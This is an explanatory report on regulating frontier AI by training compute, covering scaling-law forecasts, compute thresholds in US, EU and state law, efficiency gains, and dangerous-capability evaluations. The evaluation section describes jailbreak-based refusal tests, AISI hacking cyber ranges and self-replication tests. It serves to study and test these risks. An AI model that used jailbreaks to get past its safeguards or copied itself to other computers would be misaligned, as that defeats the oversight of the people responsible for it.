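| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
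| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-sense test in the last row, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same kind of design and roughly ten times the compute, so they had mistaken a lack of scale for a flaw in the method.

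These figures would make a poor danger line. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower the scale at which an ability appears. They were describing particular models and did not claim that an ability requires a particular amount of compute.

### The dispute over scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score tasks. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.9^30, or 4%. At 95% per step, the probability is 21%, and at 99% it is 74%. The model's accuracy per step has risen by nine percentage points, but its completion rate has risen by 70, which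 looks like a sudden jump on a graph.

Wei and colleagues had seen some of this themselves on six tasks, where they measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. The loss improved steadily even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also noted that scores jump even on tasks with a single short answer, where there are no probabilities of separate steps to multiply together.

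*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a complication specific to multiple-choice tests. A model chooses correctly when it gives the right option more probability than any wrong one, so a forecaster needs to predict how much probability the model will give to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

If a jump is only an effect of scoring, a regulator could forecast it by measuring the individual steps. But the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, since someone who breaks into a computer network may need every stage of the attack to work. Forecasting that score requires very precise per-step forecasts. With 30 steps, a forecast of 97% success per step implies success in 40% of attempts, but the result would be 29% if the true per-step figure were 96%, and 55% if it were 98%. This arithmetic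 assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects its mistakes.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and saved copies throughout training. They compared each copy's loss with its scores on 12 English and Chinese tests. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. This supports using loss to link compute to ability.

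On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the exams using the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually, but the turning point remained. It also appeared in the squared error of the model's probabilities, although that error had already fallen somewhat before the turning point. They applied these alternative scores only to the exams, so the result for mathematics is less secure.

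A loss of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't simply be used as a danger line for other developers' models, which could have the same loss and quite different abilities. Du and colleagues also found this threshold only by training models past it. The flat scores before it gave no sign of where they would start to rise.

### The same training run, repeated

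Training starts from random numbers and presents the text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how much the seed matters by training small models to add, using hundreds of seeds. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test had 40, so the models had to apply what they had learned to longer sums.

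At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer sums and one that had largely failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might see a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on luck. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error.

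They found something similar in a real language model. They erased part of a half-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others did as well as guessing or better. A version three times the size learned the format reliably. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, since a model that has not learned the format may still know the answers.

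If large models behave in the same way, the best possible forecast of a particular ability would be a probability. ICES works with probabilities too, but it has decades of data on the same stock. AI developers may never learn whether their result was typical because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, they can usually afford to train a very large model only once.

### How often task scores are predictable

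In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the results of an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, or varied too much to show a clear trend.

That proportion depends on how researchers set up the tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that used some of the same tasks. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. Scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend in one study only because its models were too similar in loss. The researchers thought better methods might eventually make such forecasts more reliable.

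Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, reached a more encouraging result by asking how high models with a given amount of compute can score. They used thousands of publicly downloadable models, most of them trained further after the initial run on text. For each of six benchmarks, or standard tests, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the curve for hard mathematics problems was at 54%.

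The curve, intended to lie above 98% of models, was fitted to models from one period and checked against those from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was hard mathematics, where new models kept scoring above the curve. Results on an instruction-following test also drifted, though less.

The two-point margin is less impressive than it sounds, because the share below the curve cannot exceed 100% and so can never be more than two points too high. Across all six benchmarks, the curve missed its target by 2.2 points on average, while a flat line, which does not vary with compute, missed by only 3.6. A further 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026 and not in the original data, provide better evidence. The old ceilings still held for most benchmarks, again with mathematics as the main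 exception.

These results are compatible with the finding that most tasks scale unpredictably, because the best score across many models can rise steadily even when individual models' scores are erratic. Lourie, Hu and Cho followed individual models' scores, while Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a large group of models could reach. In Zhang and colleagues' data, models trained with more compute often scored lower after initial training than those trained with less, but the best score attainable after further training rose consistently with compute.

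The ceiling would be more useful to a regulator than a typical score, because the danger depends on the most that anyone gets a model to do. But Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. Forecasts within the range of past experience are often enough for fisheries managers, but a limit on frontier AI would have to cover models that use more compute than any before them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new training method could raise the ceiling at the same level of compute.

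### Training after the initial run

Models' performance in mathematics shows how much the loss formula leaves out. Hoffmann's formula covers only pre-training, the initial run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, partly through reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that earned a reward.

When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions in 2023, the model did equally well, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' later data, pre-trained models were already close to the ceiling on a test of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links newer models' ability to carry out multi-step tasks to more reinforcement learning and to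 searching through possible answers. A forecast based only on pre-training loss doesn't account for either.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the ceiling rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics and from 15% to 52% on a test of knowledge between the earliest and latest models in their data. They held model size constant but not compute, so some of the gain may come from training small models on more text.

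Combining many tests into one score makes progress look more regular, but the score can hide the ability that matters. Zhang and colleagues found three statistical patterns that accounted for about 95% of the variation between models across benchmarks, and only one of them rose steadily with compute. An overall index could therefore follow compute closely even if a particular skill did not.

### Forecasts before and during a run

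Forecasts of performance on specific tasks improve once training is under way. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a small neural network that learns from the training records of other models. After seeing the first fifth of a new run, it forecast later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A conventional curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results, so they were close to accurate, unlike the error margins that Hoffmann's team first published.

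A regulator might use such a method to decide whether a run should continue. But the largest models in the experiment had only 12 billion parameters, and a developer who reached the first checkpoint of a 10^26 FLOP run would already have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would also need access to the developer's records during training.

Before a training run, a developer can forecast the model's loss and its success rates on some tasks that the developer's smaller models sometimes complete. Outsiders can estimate an upper limit on the model's scores on familiar benchmarks if earlier models have used as much compute. Neither can reliably predict whether the model will have an ability that no smaller model has shown, or how much compute that ability would require.

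Ministers could see from ICES's herring forecast how much risk a larger catch would add. If a minister doubled an AI compute limit from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the predicted loss would fall by about 0.010 using Hoffmann's constants, or 0.007 using the refit, but this research provides no way to convert either number into a probability of harm.

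## Training compute as the quantity to limit

A government can cap the number of fishing boats without predicting how many fish each one will catch. It could likewise cap training compute without a formula for the harm a model might do. For the cap to work, inspectors would have to be able to count the operations used in training, which is the easier condition to meet, and a given number of operations would have to keep producing roughly the same level of capability.

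### Counting the operations

Developers can calculate training compute with the earlier formula of six operations per parameter per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in American state law. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Developers choose the parameter and token counts before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use.

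The chips used provide a separate estimate of training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. That is 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so a run of 10^26 would take about 53,000 of these chips ten weeks. Real runs need more chips, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could tell whether a developer's account of the model was plausible.

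There is no standard way to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter, because training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that pace a 20% error equals less than two months of growth. That is reasonable as long as crossing the threshold only brings extra duties. If the threshold were a hard limit of 10^26 operations, a developer measured at 1.1 × 10^26 would have good reason to dispute the method.

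Researchers and regulators also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since later training usually adds about 1% and, in the largest case they knew of for a general model, about 14%. Companies also retrain the same model many times, which would require repeated recounts. California's definition, in the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's includes even the compute that developers use to generate artificial training data. A model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 14% more afterwards would be under a 10^26 FLOP threshold by Heim and Koessler's method but over it by California's. Such cases are probably becoming more common. Barnett (2025) noted in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that developers were spending more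 and more compute on reinforcement learning.

No independent body checks the training compute figures that developers report. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on these reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing, but those records don't cover developers' own data centres. Software can recognise AI training from a computer cluster's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have tested it only on customers who were not trying to hide anything. Chips that securely count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Fisheries have had a similar problem with mackerel, where ICES suspects that boats underreported their landings for years. Port inspectors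 can check a new catch by weighing it, but AI inspectors don't yet have an equivalent way to measure training compute.

### The laws that use the number

Governments have so far used training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Measure | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government and share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
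| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Registration, safety framework and incident reports | Registration due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | 10^26 | Public report on each model, with more duties for big spenders | Pending |

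President Biden's order of October 2023 was the earliest of these rules. It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA. The EU law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and imposes duties on that basis.

New York opened its AI safety registration portal in November 2026. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York laws use a revenue test to identify large developers, and smaller companies can still count as frontier developers. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in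 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

None of these laws prohibits a developer from training a model with 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. They resemble fishery rules that require the largest boats to carry an observer and keep a logbook but don't limit the catch.

The federal government has meanwhile moved away from compute. President Trump's order of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how high a score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before a wider release.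 The order describes this as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licence requirement.

Even so, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August, according to the Center for American Progress, but did not publish it. In October, outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that a second order followed in September together with an industry accord, and that the vice president presented both as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anyone can compare a compute threshold in a statute with an estimate of the compute used in a training run, but if the threshold is a classified score, only the government and the developers it chooses to tell know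 what it is.

Three bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold, but a model's compute wouldn't be grounds for stopping it. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend development or use of a frontier model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would let a federal testing centre impose binding limits on the inputs companies use in frontier development.

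### How legislators chose the figures

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, explains that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 approximate the compute behind the most advanced models of the time. No one derived either figure from an estimate of danger. The European Commission reasoned that nobody yet understood the abilities of models above its threshold well enough. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, five times the EU threshold and half the American one, according to the estimate used in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

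Some fisheries set a similar danger line at the smallest stock on record, which is the lowest level anyone has observed rather than a known point of collapse. But a stock that falls to its historical minimum is in unusual trouble, whereas frontier AI developers routinely exceed the previous maximum for training compute. A compute threshold based on the largest models so far is therefore out of date as soon as developers and regulators have experience with larger ones.

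### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that a regulator must decide which models to examine before examining them. Training compute is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning how the model works. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a less capable model, which a regulator would also want.

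Some indicators of danger are better than training compute, but they tend to come too late, because a regulator can't test a model before it exists or count its users before release. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and to use the test results to decide what precautions a developer must take. They would allow precautions based on compute alone only if regulators could lift them later. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, takes much the same view and treats the threshold as a filter that needs an updating procedure.

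Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024, which Cohere's paper summarises. Hooker argued that compute is an unreliable guide to a model's ability, and that ability is an unreliable guide to risk. Better data, better designs and further training can improve a model without much more compute. The harm a model does also depends on its training data, who uses it and for what purpose. A fixed threshold might therefore lead regulators to scrutinise some harmless large models and overlook dangerous small ones, while developers learn to stay just below it.

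The evidence that compute is only weakly linked to ability is less decisive than it looks. Cohere points out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a model one twentieth the size trained on twenty times as much text takes the same number of operations. In another example, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did it with two cores and four graphics chips. Graphics chips perform far more operations a second than ordinary cores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the number of operations fell. Cohere also had an interest in the question, because it builds models and cited some of its own as efficient.

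Among models built in the same year with similar methods, more compute generally means more ability, and Heim and Koessler rely on this. Hooker's argument is stronger when applied to models from different years, where this may not hold. Heim and Koessler accept that progress in methods weakens the relationship but expect this to happen gradually, and they think Hooker overlooks the limited role they give the threshold.

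How much it matters that compute can misjudge a model's danger depends on what happens when a developer crosses the threshold. If the threshold is a filter that selects models for testing, a developer whose harmless model is selected loses some time and money. If it is a cap, the model is stopped and nobody can use it. Compute may be accurate enough for a filter but too crude for a cap, and almost everyone who defends compute thresholds in this literature is defending their use as filters.

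### More models above the line

A fixed line applies to more models every year. In April 2025, by the estimates that Kumar and Manning cite, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26. They forecast the numbers for the end of 2028:

| Line (FLOP) | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
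| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They start with all the compute devoted to AI, which they assume will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, when most of it went to the largest models. In 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run accounted for 90% of the total.

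The forecast could be wrong in either direction. The data cover only models that someone judged notable, so the true numbers could be higher. The number subject to regulation could be lower, because a state or the EU won't regulate a model that is available only in China. The assumption of steady growth is also doubtful over short periods, since the largest model of 2024 in the data, OpenAI's GPT-4o, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than Gemini Ultra took the year before.

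If the number of models above 10^26 grew steadily from 2 to 81, it would be about 11 at the end of 2026. Any actual count for 2026 would have to rely on outsiders' estimates for many of the leading models, because developers often keep their training compute secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Fishery regulators, by contrast, normally know how many boats are at sea.

### Less compute for the same performance

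A fixed compute threshold also misses more models over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given performance with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute required halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. Barnett rounds the same estimate to a factor of three a year, which gives 25 months for the same tenfold reduction. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a halving time of nine months, in which case the reduction takes 30.

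| Years after a line at 10^26 | Compute for the same performance, falling threefold a year | Compute for the same performance, halving every nine months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

On either estimate, by October 2026, three years after Biden's order, a developer could have matched the performance that 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2023 while staying under even the EU's lower threshold.

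These are averages, and the saving at the frontier may be quite different. Some improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but others save more as the run grows. Suppose an old method's reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls as C^−0.18, where C is the compute. A new method does no better at 10^20 FLOP, but beyond that its loss falls as C^−0.20. The new method then halves the compute needed to match an old run of 10^23 FLOP and cuts the compute needed to match one of 10^26 to a quarter. If many improvements work this way, a rate measured mostly on small models will understate how fast a threshold at 10^26 goes out of date. It would also overstate the progress available to developers whom a strict cap confined to small runs.

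The eight-month figure describes pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements to a finished model can help as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. If pre-training efficiency triples each year, that equals about a year and a half to nearly three years of pre-training progress. These improvements require few extra operations, so a law that counts those operations, as California's does, still captures little of their effect. Zhang and colleagues measured a steep rise in small models' mathematics scores, which suggests how much pre-training progress and later improvements together can raise a single skill.

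Other gains don't appear in the count either. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, can pass on abilities that originally took far more compute. A finished model may also do better if it uses more operations on each question. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds leave out the operations used in running a model. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they do for a user willing to pay for more computation.

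Falling prices are weak evidence of the same trend, though people often cite them. By the formula from the previous section, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could train either a model with 91 billion parameters or, using more text, one with 29 billion and nearly the same loss. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller one costs about a third as much to run, even though training it took just as many operations. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower margins. A regulator can therefore learn little from a price cut about how many training operations to allow.

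Cheaper chips lower the cost of training. Barnett estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. The cost of 10^26 operations would then fall by about a quarter each year, while the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance would fall by about three quarters. Heim and Koessler point out that a compute threshold spares small companies, and this will remain true for some time. But small companies will be able to afford models with the abilities that originally justified the threshold long before they can afford a training run that reaches it.

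Fisheries managers who limit boats or days at sea face a slower version of this problem, because each boat tends to catch more as crews and equipment improve. In the invented cod example, crews needed ten years to catch 48% more. At a threefold yearly gain, AI developers improve by the same percentage in just over four months.

### Would a cap slow the progress itself?

A fixed cap could still slow the growth of effective compute, meaning training operations adjusted for better methods. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. With runs held at 10^26 operations, it would grow threefold a year, and a tenfold gain would take 25 months instead of 11. The delay would be longer if the cap also slowed the research that produces better methods, a possibility Barnett examined.

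Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, Barnett added up the computing operations (FLOP) in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. The experiments for the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/2,500,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations because they only made existing calculations faster, with mathematically identical results.

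Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations even under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A cap on only the largest training runs would be far looser than either. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

The estimate leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models, which is a reason to expect strict caps to slow research more than the figures suggest. But researchers short of compute would also plan smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, which would reduce the slowdown. The list also omits secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything done after pre-training. It is hard to say whether those omissions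 make the figures overstate or understate the effect of caps.

The situation may change as research requires more compute. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress. The cap would have to cover every experiment in a laboratory, not only the final run, and would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

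### Moving the line

Legislators could plan to revise the threshold. Ansari notes that the EU can change its threshold but has no formula or timetable for revisions. Erben and colleagues have proposed raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. An American bill of September 2025 would make revision harder, because a new definition proposed by the energy secretary would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The five years that ICES may leave between revisions of its reference points would be too long for AI. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of 243 in that time.

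There are good reasons to move the compute line in either direction. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because they let dangerous models fall below it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it: regulators may learn that models just above the line are fairly safe, or the rules may start to burden companies too small to bear them. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack, and neither is related to the number of operations in a training run. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the line but not lower it. That keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but it leaves the regulator unable to respond when methods improve.

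Another remedy is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, whereas the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing.

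A relative line, however, moves with the largest training run, regardless of how dangerous the models below it are. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the rule stops covering a record-setting model after about 20 months, although the model is no less capable than before. By then another developer could train its equal with about a sixth of the compute, well below the line. A relative line is therefore acceptable for studying unfamiliar abilities when they first appear, but useless for keeping a known dangerous ability out of circulation. A cap defined this way would also need an accurate figure for the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret, and each new record would loosen the limit for everyone else.

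Regulators can use financial thresholds alongside compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such a test exempts small companies even as computing gets cheaper. Because it would also exempt a small company that had built something dangerous cheaply, it does more to limit the regulator's workload than to reduce the risk.

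The remaining option is to lower the threshold on a schedule as methods improve. A fishery manager who limits days at sea can cut them by a few per cent a year as boats improve, then weigh the landings to see whether the cut was right. An AI regulator who started at 10^26 operations and followed the estimate of a threefold improvement a year would reach 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which would cover far more models than the 30 or so that were above 10^25 in April 2025. If the true rate were twofold, the threshold should have been 1.25 × 10^25 instead. The regulator can't tell which rate is right from the count of operations, so it would have to measure what models near the threshold can do.

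## Measuring dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds for them

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the closest thing AI has to a fish survey. Testers choose tasks that someone planning severe harm would have to complete, give them to a model and record how often it succeeds.

Dangerous-capability evaluations differ from ordinary benchmarks, which cover a general skill such as mathematics, mainly in how testers choose the tasks. Testers start from a threat model, a description of who might do the harm and what currently stops them. They then look for tasks that would show whether an AI model removes that obstacle.

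Safety tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking tests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59%, even though it is much worse at hacking. Testers who want to measure capability often switch the safeguards off, since someone who stole the model could do the same.

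To estimate the risk from a model's capability, someone would have to combine the test result with the number of people likely to misuse the model, the share of them that the safeguards would stop, and the strength of the victims' defences. Capability tests don't produce an estimate like the one ICES gave ministers for mackerel, which showed the chance of the stock ending up below the danger line for each catch they might choose.

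### How testers measure a capability

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. Specialists often write new questions so that the model can't have seen them. A program puts each question to the model and checks the reply against the key. If there are four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so only the part of a score above that suggests knowledge. Specialists may take the same test for comparison. Testers can repeat the test in an afternoon for every new model, but it doesn't measure whether the model can help someone apply what it knows. A model may know why a laboratory procedure fails and still be unable to guide a beginner through it.

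To test what a model can do unaided, testers put it on an isolated computer with software tools, give it a goal and let it work until it succeeds, gives up or reaches its token limit. For hacking, they usually hide a piece of text behind a security flaw, and a program checks whether the model has found it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sorts AISI's hacking tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. AISI also tests models on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

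A real attacker has to combine dozens of such skills, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the step count adds valuable information. It can also show that a model is getting close before it has ever succeeded, which a pass-or-fail score can't.

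Unlike these designs, an uplift trial measures how much a model adds to what a person could do anyway. It works like a trial of a medicine. Testers recruit people with the background of the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to work with the model or with only the internet. Both groups do the same task, such as writing a plan or carrying out a harmless laboratory procedure, and graders mark the results without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. These trials are slow and need many people. If 20% succeed without the model, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate.

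### The wording of capability thresholds

Developers write their thresholds as descriptions of what a model could do. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI sets two levels. Models at the High level need strong safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development.

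| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Hacking | No threshold in its main table | Critical: carries out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal" | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
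| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5", or AI progress doubles in speed | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

Some of the thresholds are partly numerical. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has a further threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. For this threshold, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars that, without AI help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

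But none of these numbers is a test score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and another senior official make the final decision on its risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject them.

In the invented fishery, the danger line and the estimate were both in tonnes, so assessors could subtract one from the other to find the gap. They couldn't do that with a 73% success rate on expert hacking tasks and a threshold worded as "significantly help". Somebody has to judge whether that success rate amounts to significant help, and two careful people could disagree.

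Developers also disagree about the baseline, which matters because a model's help only counts if people couldn't have got it elsewhere. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, suggests a comparison with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. It would be hard to reproduce either baseline in a trial today, because the control group has today's internet, which would still differ from the internet of 2021 even if the trial banned chatbots.

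The thresholds for AI research come closest to a fishery's reference points because the speed of research can be measured. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's example is an improvement that took about 20 weeks in 2024 and now takes four. Anthropic's doubling would only cut those 20 weeks to ten, so one company could have crossed its threshold while the other was still far from its own. National danger thresholds for fish stocks differ just as widely.

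Even these thresholds require a judgement about cause. Anthropic counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains much of it, since a company could also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. OpenAI calls its fivefold figure a lagging indicator and requires the pace to last for several months, so the acceleration would be well under way by the time anyone was sure of the measurement.

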